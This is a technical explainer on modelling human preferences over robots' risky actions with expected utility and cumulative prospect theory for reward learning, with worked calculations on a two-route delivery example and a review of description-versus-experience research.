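# Expected utility and prospect theory as models of human preferences over risky robot behaviour

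## People choosing between robot behaviours whose outcomes are uncertain

Expected utility theory and prospect theory are two accounts of how people choose when they know the possible outcomes of each option but not which one will occur. Economists and psychologists developed both mainly by studying choices about money, such as whether to take a sure sum or a gamble. Roboticists adopted them because a robot's actions also have uncertain outcomes. For example, a delivery robot that cuts through a crowd usually arrives sooner but occasionally hits someone. A person deciding whether it should do this is weighing a likely small benefit against a small chance of harm. Engineers who want the robot to learn from that decision have to assume something about how the person weighed the outcomes, and the two theories supply different assumptions.

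### How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

A reward function is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Writing one by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple hand-written rule often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anybody wanted. The researchers instead used preference-based reward learning. They showed people pairs of clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. People typically took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the robot to score highly on it.

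*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives a current example, in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. Software reduces each trajectory (the arm's whole path through time) to a few features: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table, and how upright the mug stays. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the unknown weights represent how much a particular user cares about each one. The user sees two trajectories and picks one. The software updates its estimate of the weights, then selects the next pair so that the user's choice should be as informative as possible.

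The step from "she picked this one" to "so her weights are probably these" needs a model of choice, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(A) - V(B))}}$$

Here V is the value of an option, which for a clip is its total reward, and β sets how noisy people's choices are. At β = 0, people are equally likely to pick either option. When β is large, they almost always pick the higher-value one.

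Suppose the person values each metre of clearance at 2 points and subtracts half a point for each second the delivery takes. A direct path takes 4 seconds and passes half a metre from her, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. A wide path takes 6 seconds and stays 1.5 metres away, so it scores 3 − 3 = 0. The difference is 1, and with β = 1 she picks the wide path with probability 0.73. The robot's software has to infer her weights from her choices. Its hypotheses might also include one in which clearance is worth only 1 point per metre, in which case both paths score −1.5 and she would pick either with probability 0.5. If she picks the wide path, the odds shift towards the 2-point hypothesis by a factor of 0.73/0.5, or about 1.5. This is weak evidence, which is why these methods use many questions.

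Christiano and colleagues compared this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the answer is obvious. As a result, no predicted preference can exceed 95%.

According to Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, summed reward is still the most common basis for modelling preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the wider family to which these methods belong. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object that a single overall verdict combines speed, safety and care, and they let people name their own criteria and compare trajectories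 on each. But even when people compare two trajectories on safety, each trajectory shows only one outcome.

### One motion, many outcomes

When a robot plans a motion, the outcome is still uncertain. Pedestrians may not step aside, and a grasp may slip. The planner therefore chooses between outcome distributions, which give the possible results of each action and their probabilities. In a cup-stacking task that the Stanford AI Lab describes, a person and a robot arm could build a tower that was quick to stack or one that took longer, and the quick one fell about 80% of the time.

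In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) approximated the outcome distribution of each robot action by simulating it 50 times. The simulated robot moved among pedestrians in corridors, doorways and open spaces, and had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each run, they recorded how close the robot came to anyone, how far pedestrians had to deviate, how much progress the robot made, how smooth its path was, and how many collisions occurred. Fifty runs can miss rare events. If an action had a 2% chance of causing a collision, about 36% of such batches would contain no collisions.

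The example that will recur from here on has a robot choosing between two routes to the same place.

| Route | What happens | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, through the busy hallway | Arrives quickly | +10 | 0.98 |
| A, through the busy hallway | Collides with someone | −100 | 0.02 |
| B, the long way round | Arrives slowly | +5 | 1 |

Suppose we film the two routes and ask someone to compare the clips. In 49 cases out of 50, the clip of route A shows a quick trip without a collision, and she prefers it to the slow trip on route B. In the remaining case, it ends in a collision, and she prefers route B. Both answers are sensible, but neither reflects her preference about route A as a plan, because the clip doesn't show her the 2% chance of a collision.

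Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that even infinitely many error-free rankings of clips can fail to determine the robot's best action. In their counterexample, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action wins or loses with equal probability, where losing is worth −10. Someone who ranks the three possible clips without error puts the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether winning is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if winning is worth 11.

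The two routes behave the same way. Quick trip, slow trip, collision: that is the order whether a collision costs 100 or 300. At 100, route A averages 7.8, comfortably above route B's 5. At 300 it averages 3.8 and the robot should go round. (The switch comes at 240.)

People's choices are noisy, and under the Bradley-Terry model, how often they choose one option over another reveals the size of the difference in reward between the two. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that with unlimited data this recovers how large the rewards are as well as their order, but they stressed that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form. Without noise, the choices reveal only an ordering, which they call "insufficient in stochastic environments".

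How often people choose each option seems to reveal very little about how bad they consider a rare disaster. With β = 1, the model predicts that people will prefer a slow trip to a collision virtually every time, whether the collision is valued at −100 or −300. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the predicted rate is 95% in both cases, so the answers can't distinguish the two values. A β of 0.01 would give different rates for them, but it would also make people nearly indifferent between +10 and +5.

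Some recent robot work relies even more on outcomes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a setting, common in robot reward models, in which no person makes the comparisons. The paper pairs one successful trajectory with one failed one and labels the success as preferred. Under that rule, a reckless grasp that happened to hold is labelled as preferred to a careful one that happened to slip.

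Knox and colleagues also criticise summed reward because it can favour a bad decision that turns out well by luck, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which one they judge. They propose scoring a trajectory by regret, meaning how far each decision in it fell short of the best one available. Both clips of route A would then get the same score, since the robot made the same decision in each.

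The regret model is an improvement for this purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem of risk attitudes. "Best available" in Knox and colleagues' definition means best on average, so the model assumes that a person weighs a 2% chance as 2%. They collected human preferences in a task with no randomness, so their data can't be used to test this assumption.

The more direct repair is to show people the plan itself, with its possible outcomes and their chances, and ask them to compare outcome distributions. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that V is now the value of a whole distribution. *Reward-Rational (Implicit) Choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general model of human feedback that already allows a person's options to be distributions over trajectories, and in which she tends to pick the option with the highest average reward. For ordinary comparisons, however,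 the paper reduces each option to the single trajectory on the screen. Skalse and colleagues also showed that if people choose by the average, their choices between distributions of trajectories would determine the total reward of each trajectory, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The two theories disagree about whether people do choose that way, though one has to be careful about what is being averaged.

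### Expected reward, expected utility and prospect theory

Expected reward is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. For route A, this is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Much robotics research uses a noisy-rational model of people, in which they choose the option with the higher expected reward more often, but with random error.

Unlike expected reward, expected utility first converts each reward into a utility. The conversion may be curved, so that a second 100 dollars is worth less to someone than the first. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses the choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80% chance of 130 dollars. The gamble averages 104 dollars, but people tend to take the certain 100. Expected utility can explain this choice, which contradicts expected reward. If utility were the square root of the number of dollars, for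 example, the certain 100 dollars would have a utility of 10 and the gamble an expected utility of about 9.1.

Robotics papers often treat expected utility and expected reward as the same thing. Tung and colleagues, for example, use "expected utility" for a probability-weighted sum of linear rewards, which is expected reward. This is harmless if a robot infers a separate number for each outcome from people's choices between gambles, because those numbers include any curvature and "reward" then means utility. The distinction matters when the rewards are fixed in dollars or points, or when the software requires them to be a linear weighted sum of features. An experiment that then compares prospect theory with "expected utility" tests it only against the weakest version of expected utility, in which utility is linear. If prospect theory wins, a curved utility might have done as well.

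Under expected utility, a person judges how good or bad each outcome would be for her and weights that value by the outcome's actual probability. If she turns down route A, it is because she considers a collision so bad, relative to the time saved, that even a 2% chance of one is too much.

Under prospect theory, whose cumulative version (CPT) Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, she sees outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as an uneventful trip. A loss weighs more with her than a gain of the same size. She also treats rare events as if they were more likely than they are, and likely events as if they were less likely. So she might turn down route A even if she agrees that −100 is the right value for a collision, because she counts the collision as a loss and treats its 2% probability as if it were higher.

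A single refusal of route A could mean that she considers a collision very bad or that she overweights its small probability. Varying the probability can help distinguish these explanations. If she considers a collision that bad, she should judge it equally bad whether the chance of it is 0.2% or 20%. If she overweights small probabilities, the effect should be proportionally greater at 0.2% and should fade or reverse as the probability grows. Software that confuses the two will learn a reward function in which collisions are worse than she thinks they are, then apply it where the probabilities are quite different. Tung and colleagues warn of this error and test for it, so far only with simulated users.

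### Three questions the literature mixes

When a person faces a risk near a robot, the robot has to predict what she will do. Kwon and colleagues imagine an autonomous car waiting to turn left across the path of a human driver whose light has just turned yellow. The car has to anticipate whether she will brake or speed up, regardless of which is wiser, so a model is better for this purpose if it captures her bad habits.

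A person choosing between robot behaviours is deciding how a machine will act, and the risk often falls on other people. For example, a user might choose between two routes for a robot when someone else is in the hallway. She may not weigh a 2% risk of a collision there as she would weigh a 2% risk to herself at a traffic light. Similarly, a driver who regularly runs yellow lights may still want her robot car to stop at them.

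We can't determine what the robot ought to do from data about people's choices alone. The robot's behaviour also affects the pedestrian, and nobody asked him what he prefers. If someone pointed out to the user that she was treating a 2% chance like a 6% chance, she might or might not want the robot to use the real figure.

Kwon and colleagues call people's risk-averse choices "suboptimal" throughout, which judges the choices as well as describing them. That judgement depends on the stakes, as their two traffic-light examples show. In their opening example, the driver has a 95% chance of making the light, failure could mean a ticket or a crash, and they call stopping the rational choice. In their experiment, the light again turns red only 5% of the time, but failure means a 500-dollar ticket and stopping means a late fee on a rental car, and they call stopping suboptimal. Both judgements can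 be correct by expected reward. But if a participant stopped because she pictured a crash as well as a ticket, they would still count her choice as suboptimal.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explicitly separate describing how people form preferences from prescribing how people should express them, and they work on the latter. They train people, or reword the question, so that the answers fit the model the learning algorithm assumes, while trying not to change the underlying reward function. They set risk aversion aside, though they think the method might extend to it. Extending it could mean coaching a user to treat a 2% chance of collision as 2% before she answers. This would remove an error if she had only misjudged the chance, but if she cares about rare collisions out of proportion to their probability, and would say so on reflection, it would remove part of what the robot was supposed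 to learn.

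## How to compute the value of a risky behaviour under each model

Expected utility and CPT both take a distribution over outcomes, with a reward attached to each outcome, and produce a single number, V, which then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. In standard CPT, a person gives a 2% chance of a loss a weight of about 6.2%, and this weight determines the choice between the two routes.

### Expected utility

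If outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ and the person assigns it utility u(xᵢ), the expected utility is

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

With u(x) = x, this is expected reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the four conditions from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the formula in 1944. The first two are that a person can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences are never circular. The third, continuity, is that for any three outcomes, she finds some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one.

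The fourth axiom, independence, is the main reason that expected utility weights each outcome's utility by its probability. If she prefers route A to route B, she must also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is. Suppose the lift is broken half the time, and the robot then goes nowhere on either route. According to the axiom, this shouldn't change which route she prefers for the times when the lift works.

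We can show that this makes value linear in probability by giving the best outcome on the two routes (a quick arrival) a utility of 1 and the worst (a collision) a utility of 0. Continuity implies that, for some probability s, she is indifferent between the slow trip for certain and a gamble that gives a quick arrival with probability s and a collision otherwise. We set the utility of the slow trip to s. Independence lets us replace any outcome inside a larger lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing how much she likes the lottery. After all the replacements, only quick arrivals and collisions remain, and the total chance of a quick arrival is the sum in the formula. She prefers a higher chance of a quick arrival, so that sum ranks every lottery.

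Route A consists of only those two outcomes, and its expected utility is 0.98. So she chooses route A if s is below 0.98. She chooses route B if s is above 0.98, which means she would insist on more than a 98% chance of a quick arrival before giving up the certain slow one. Expected utility theory allows either choice, but requires her other choices to be consistent with it.

The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares utility to temperature, which we convert from Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by one number and adding another. We can therefore set the quick trip at 10 and the slow trip at 5, as in the table of routes, and express her attitude to risk entirely through the utility of a collision. She still switches to route B when that utility falls to −240.

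A curved utility function can also make the person choose route B. If utility flattens as rewards grow, a gain adds less utility than an equal loss removes, which makes her risk-averse. One example is u(x) = −e^(−0.02x), which is also defined for negative rewards. With this curve, route A is worth the same to her as a sure reward of about 2.6, so she chooses route B. If we rescale the curve so that the quick and slow trips are again at 10 and 5, the collision's utility is about −370, so for this one choice, curving the utility function is equivalent to giving the collision a lower reward.

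Independence also makes every percentage point of risk count equally, so cutting the chance of a collision from 2% to 1% is worth as much as cutting it from 1% to zero. Many people don't choose that way, as Maurice Allais argued with a counterexample in 1953. CPT keeps only a weaker version of the axiom, restricted to options under which the possible events rank in the same order from best to worst.

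### Cumulative prospect theory

The CPT calculation has six steps.

1. Choose a reference point and rewrite each outcome as a gain or a loss from it. For the moment, let it be a reward of 0.
2. Convert each gain or loss x into a subjective value v(x), using the formula below.
3. Rank the outcomes from worst to best.
4. For each gain, find the probability of doing at least that well and the probability of doing strictly better. For each loss, find the probability of doing at least that badly and the probability of doing strictly worse.
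5. Apply a weighting function to both probabilities, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses, and subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the outcome's decision weight.
6. Multiply each value by its decision weight and add up the products.

The value function in step 2 is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

When α and β are below 1, each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. When λ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

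For steps 4 to 6, number the outcomes from the worst loss, x₋ₘ, to the best gain, xₙ. Then

$$\pi_i^+ = w^+(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w^+(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n)$$

$$\pi_i^- = w^-(p_{-m} + \dots + p_i) - w^-(p_{-m} + \dots + p_{i-1})$$

$$V = \sum_{i<0} \pi_i^-\,v(x_i) + \sum_{i>0} \pi_i^+\,v(x_i)$$

An outcome exactly at the reference point has a value of zero, so it drops out. (For a continuous range of outcomes, the sums become integrals.)

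Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used these weighting functions:

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad w^-(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta})^{1/\delta}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between sure sums and two-outcome gambles for hypothetical money, and fitted the model to each student separately. The median estimates are now the standard parameters: α = 0.88, β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. The largest sums in the main set of gambles were 400 dollars, and no gamble involved an outcome like a collision with a pedestrian, so for robots these numbers are little more than a convenient default.

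### The two routes worked through

With the standard parameters and a reference point of 0, the calculation for the two routes is:

| Outcome | Reward | Value | Probability | Decision weight | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick arrival | +10 | 7.59 | 0.98 | 0.871 | 6.61 |
| A: collision | −100 | −129.5 | 0.02 | 0.062 | −8.08 |
| B: slow arrival | +5 | 4.12 | 1 | 1 | 4.12 |

Route A has a CPT value of about −1.5 and route B about 4.1, so CPT predicts that she will take the long way round. These values aren't in units of reward, but each can be converted to the sure reward that has the same value. For route A, that is a loss of about 0.6. With the same rewards, the expected-reward model predicts that she will take the hallway.

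With β = 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula (this β is the noise setting, not the β in the value function), the chance that she picks route B is 99.6% under CPT and 6% under expected reward. The comparison is slightly unfair because it uses the same β for both models, and a point of CPT value isn't the same size as a point of reward. Each model needs its own noise setting.

CPT differs from expected reward in both its value function and its probability weighting. Switching them on separately shows which one is responsible:

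| Calculation | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 7.8 | 5 | A |
| CPT value function, true probabilities | 4.8 | 4.1 | A |
| CPT weights, rewards as given | 2.5 | 5 | B |
| Full CPT | −1.5 | 4.1 | B |

Loss aversion alone narrows the gap but leaves route A ahead. Adding probability weighting reverses the preference. Most of that effect comes from overweighting the collision, although underweighting the 98% chance of a quick arrival would be just about enough by itself. I wouldn't generalize this result to everyone, since it depends on using the median λ. Someone with a λ above about 2.9 would refuse the hallway even if she weighted every probability correctly.

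We still can't tell which model is right from her refusal of route A, since it also fits expected utility if she values a collision below −240. Knowing the exact risk at which she changes her mind wouldn't be enough either. Under CPT with the standard parameters, she accepts the hallway once the chance of a collision falls below about 0.45%, but an expected utility maximiser who values a collision at about −1,100 has the same cutoff. We need several such cutoffs, at different probabilities, to distinguish the models.

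Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, give a second example that is handy for checking code. A safe bet pays 20 euros with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing. A risky bet gains 50 euros with probability 0.51, changes nothing with probability 0.05 and loses 5 euros with probability 0.44. The risky bet has the higher average, 23.3 against 19, but most people tend to choose the safe one. CPT agrees with them, at about 11.1 for the safe bet and 9.45 for the risky one. (The paper prints 10.19 for the risky bet, which doesn't follow from the parameters it lists, but the order is the same.)

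### Why the outcomes need ranking

Ranking makes no difference on route A, which has only one gain and one loss. Suppose that a more detailed simulation of the hallway distinguishes four outcomes:

| Outcome | Reward | Probability | Calculation | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick arrival | +10 | 0.80 | w⁺(0.80) | 0.607 |
| Delayed arrival | +6 | 0.13 | w⁺(0.93) − w⁺(0.80) | 0.149 |
| Someone jumps aside | −20 | 0.05 | w⁻(0.07) − w⁻(0.02) | 0.075 |
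| Collision | −100 | 0.02 | w⁻(0.02) | 0.062 |

The expected reward is 5.78, still better than the long way round, and the CPT value is about −5.1. As the third row shows, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the other outcomes as well as on its own probability. If making someone jump aside were the only thing that could go wrong, its 5% chance would get a weight of 11.1%. Because a collision ranks below it, its weight is 7.5%.

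*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives a way to interpret the decision weights. In the hallway example, there is a 7% chance of losing at least as much as when someone jumps aside, and a 2% chance of also losing the additional amount that a collision would bring. The person distorts these two probabilities, and the decision weights are calculated from the distorted values.

Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 version weighted each outcome's probability separately, which can produce serious errors when there are many outcomes. For example, suppose a third route has ten equally likely rewards of 4.0, 4.1 and so on up to 4.9, all worse than route B's certain 5. A 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of 18.6%, so the ten weights add up to 1.86, and the third route scores 6.9 against 4.1 for route B. The rule gives the higher score to an option that is worse whatever happens,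 which violates what economists call stochastic dominance. With ranking, the ten weights add up to exactly 1, so the third route must score less than route B.

Tversky and Kahneman note two possible fixes for the older rule. One assumes that people discard obviously dominated options before weighing the rest, and the other rescales the weights to add up to 1. They preferred ranking, which removes the problem without either fix.

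The problem is worse for robots than for gamblers because simulations produce many distinct outcomes. Tung and colleagues ran each action 50 times. If every run gives a slightly different positive reward, each reward has a probability of 0.02, and weighting them separately gives each a weight of 0.081. The weights then add up to about 4, so the action's value is roughly four times what it should be. A programmer who tests the code only on examples like route A won't notice the mistake.

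Ranking the outcomes makes the calculation coherent, but it may not describe how people weigh 50 outcomes, since the standard parameters come from gambles with only two. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought the cumulative formula was unlikely to be accurate in detail, and suspected that decision weights vary with the number of outcomes and the spacing between them.

### Rare events and the choice of weighting function

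Prelec proposed a different weighting function:

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

This α is unrelated to the exponent in the value function. The closer it is to 1, the closer the weights are to the true probabilities. The curve crosses from overweighting to underweighting at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of α. A second parameter, which multiplies (−ln p)^α, lets the crossing point move. Tversky and Kahneman chose their function partly because it fitted well with one parameter, whereas Prelec derived his from conditions on preferences. His main condition is that a pattern of indifference between simple gambles must still hold, once the prizes have been adjusted, when every gamble pays only after two independent successes in a row, or any other number of them.

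The following table compares the functions. It uses the standard parameters for Tversky and Kahneman's function and α = 0.65 for Prelec's, a value he used to illustrate small probabilities.

| True probability | Tversky and Kahneman, gains | Tversky and Kahneman, losses | Prelec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.022% | 0.0072% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.84% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 8.1% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
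| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 45.5% |
| 98% | 87.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% |

For probabilities between 10% and 50%, it hardly matters whether one uses Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function or Prelec's. At 2%, using Prelec's lowers the value of route A from −1.5 to −4.4, though the choice stays the same. At one in a million, Prelec's weight for a loss is more than 50 times Tversky and Kahneman's. The functions also differ in how much a change in a tiny risk matters. If the chance of a collision doubles from one in a million to two in a million, its weight rises by about 60% under Tversky and Kahneman's function for losses and by about 20% under Prelec's, while under expected utility it doubles.

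The probabilities of serious robot accidents are mostly in the top rows of that table, where the evidence is weakest. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so even the 2% in the route example is an extrapolation. They also warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it, and no smooth curve of this kind can represent both responses. For a risk of one in a million, the CPT value depends mostly on which formula the engineer picked.

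### Where to put zero

The calculations so far use a reward of 0 as the reference point. Kwon and colleagues do the same in their robot model, treating positive rewards as gains and negative ones as losses. But a user who is accustomed to quick deliveries might treat the quick trip as normal. If the reference point moves to +10 with everything else unchanged, route B becomes a certain loss of 5, and route A becomes a 2% chance of losing 110. CPT now gives −8.8 for route A and −9.3 for route B, so she sends the robot down the hallway.

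This is a particular problem for learned rewards. Bradley-Terry comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every outcome leaves the predicted answers unchanged, and the data can't determine where zero belongs. Moving zero doesn't affect the choice under expected reward, but it can reverse the choice under CPT, as in the example above. Changing the unit is less of a problem because α and β are equal in the standard parameters, so doubling every gain and loss multiplies every CPT value by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

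CPT gives little guidance on choosing the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman place that choice in an earlier "framing" phase, in which the person works out what her options are, and say that no formal theory of this phase exists. An engineer has to ask users what they regard as normal, estimate the reference point from their choices, or assume one.

### Weights that don't add up to one

On route A, the decision weights are 0.871 and 0.062, which add up to 0.933. Decision weights add up to 1 when all the outcomes are gains or all are losses. Route A has both, and the weights for gains and losses come from separate functions, so their sum can be more or less than 1. The missing 0.067 has the same effect as a small extra chance of ending up at the reference point, which has a value of zero.

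Kwon and colleagues divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. This doesn't change the value of a behaviour whose outcomes are all gains or all losses. For route A, it lowers the value only slightly, from −1.47 to −1.57. But suppose the risk in the hallway is a bump worth −28 instead of a collision worth −100. Standard CPT then values route A at 3.97, just below route B's 4.12. Rescaling the weights raises route A's value to 4.26, which reverses the choice.

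Rescaling can also bring back the violation of dominance that ranking was meant to remove. Suppose the route still has a 2% chance of a collision at −100. If an uneventful trip is worth −0.01, both outcomes are losses, the weights already add up to 1, and the route scores −8.1. If the trip is worth +0.01, the route is strictly better, but its score falls to −8.6. It now mixes a gain with a loss, so the weights add up to 0.933, and dividing by that sum increases the collision's weight. Standard CPT has no such jump, because an outcome's contribution shrinks to zero as it approaches the reference point from either side. The two versions are different models whenever gains and losses mix, so a λ or γ fitted with one doesn't carry over to the other.

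## How to show people the risks they are comparing

The CPT calculation for route A starts from a 2% chance of a collision. An engineer can show that risk to the person choosing as a percentage, a count such as 2 trips in 100, a set of simulator clips, or repeated live trials with the robot. People who read about a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about it from samples tend to choose as if it were less likely. The display can therefore affect which theory appears to fit their choices.

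### What speaks for each display

A percentage is exact and quick to read. It also works for a risk of one in a million, which nobody could learn from clips. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study also read the odds, so the standard CPT parameters apply most directly to this display. But a percentage doesn't show the user what a collision looks like, so she may be picturing anything from a brushed sleeve to a broken hip.

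A count carries the same information as a percentage, and a grid of 100 small figures with 2 coloured in lets a user see it at a glance. Every option needs the same total, because 20 collisions in 1,000 trips may sound worse than 2 in 100. A count can also mean either a known rate or the tally from a sample. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) argues that this difference matters because it determines how confident a person can be that one option is better on average. One collision in 50 simulated runs is compatible with a true chance of anything from about 0.05% to 11% (a 95% confidence interval), so a user who reads "1 of 50 simulated runs" may reasonably take the figure less seriously than a known rate of 2%.

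Clips show how bad each outcome is, but they take time to watch. If a trip lasts ten seconds, fifty clips of one route take more than eight minutes.

Live trials come closest to how an owner gets to know a robot. However, she sees only the result of the route she chose, so one early collision may put her off the hallway before she can learn how rare collisions are. If she keeps using the hallway, the robot will take 50 trips on average to have its first collision, which will be with a real person.

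### Reading about a risk and sampling it

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between gambles for small sums of real money. Half of the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of the six pairs of gambles, so each group gave 25 answers per pair.

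In the pair most like the two routes, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth 2 cents. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. The readers gambled more often than the samplers when the rare outcome was a gain. Given a choice between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of the samplers. Both results make sense if the readers gave the 10% outcome more weight than the samplers did. Across the six pairs, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average.

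Live trials give a similar result. Hertwig and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two buttons and received the outcome each time. They chose an 80% chance of 4 over a certain 3 in 63% of cases. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same gamble in words, only 20% of people chose it.

Pooled data show a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how the gap was defined. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, as in the route example, where Route B is certain. It was about 7.5 points when both options were risky. When one option was certain, the gap also grew as the rare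 outcome became rarer.

### What a small set of clips leaves out

Much of this gap comes from sampling error. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, samplers drew a median of 15 outcomes per pair of gambles, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the pair with the 10% chance of losing 32, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. In Wulff and colleagues' data, people who chose when to stop sampling missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

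A collision that happens 2% of the time is even easier to miss. The chance that five random clips contain no collision is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. For fifty clips it is still 36%, and the user would have to watch 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing a collision. If one does appear among five clips, the user sees collisions in at least a fifth of the clips, at least ten times the true rate.

Suppose users value a collision at −300 and weigh risks by expected reward, so they would send the robot the long way round if they knew the odds. Each user watches five random clips of route A and assumes they are representative. About 90% of users see five quick trips with no collision and choose the hallway. Software that assumes they knew about the 2% chance of a collision will infer that they consider a collision much less serious than they do, or that they underweight small probabilities. Both conclusions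 are wrong, and collecting more answers in the same way will make the software more confident in them.

Five clips can be enough for more common outcomes. The cup-stacking study showed people five videos of each tower, so four falls and one success would exactly represent a tower that falls 80% of the time. To represent a 2% chance exactly, the engineer needs fifty clips, one of which shows a collision. Alternatively, she can sample the clips at random, record which ones each user saw, and fit the model using the frequency of collisions in those clips instead of the simulator's 2%.

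The position of the collision in the sequence may matter too. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Wulff and colleagues found this recency effect only when people decided when to stop drawing. Fixing the number of clips in advance and shuffling them is therefore safer.

### Whether people also weight sampled risks differently

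Researchers disagree about how much of the gap remains once sampling error is removed. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, attribute almost all of it to sampling error. They reanalysed Hertwig and colleagues' data and found that prospect theory agreed with most choices when they applied it to the frequencies each student had seen. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the probabilities. These estimates closely matched the sampled frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory predicted 63% of the choices from the estimates, compared with 40% from the true probabilities. On this account, people overweight rare events that they know about, but samplers often don't know about them. The evidence that samplers miss rare events is stronger than the evidence that they overweight the ones they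 know about, since 63% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Wulff and colleagues tested whether sampling error explains the gap by selecting trials in which the sampled frequency was within a tenth of the true probability, such as 9% to 11% for a true 10%. A gap remained in five of the six gambles with enough of these trials, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

It is less clear how people weight the frequencies they have seen. Of the published analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that people underweighted rare events after sampling and 14 found that they overweighted them. The weighting may depend on whether one of the options is certain. In Wulff and colleagues' own fits, people weighted probabilities roughly correctly when they sampled a risky option and a certain one, but overweighted rare events when both options were risky. They advise caution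 about these fits.

If that pattern holds for robots, the display could change which route CPT predicts a user will choose. With the standard parameters, CPT predicts that a user who reads about the 2% chance will choose the long way round. If she has instead watched fifty clips with one collision and weights the probabilities correctly, the same value function slightly favours the hallway. A weighting function fitted to answers about percentages may therefore poorly predict the choices of people who learned the risk by watching the robot.

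Clips may also make expected reward look like a better model. Wulff and colleagues found that people chose the option with the higher expected value in a median of 55% of described choices. After sampling every possible outcome, they chose the option with the higher average in their sample 66% of the time. Part of the difference arises because small samples exaggerate the gap between the options, which makes the choice easier.

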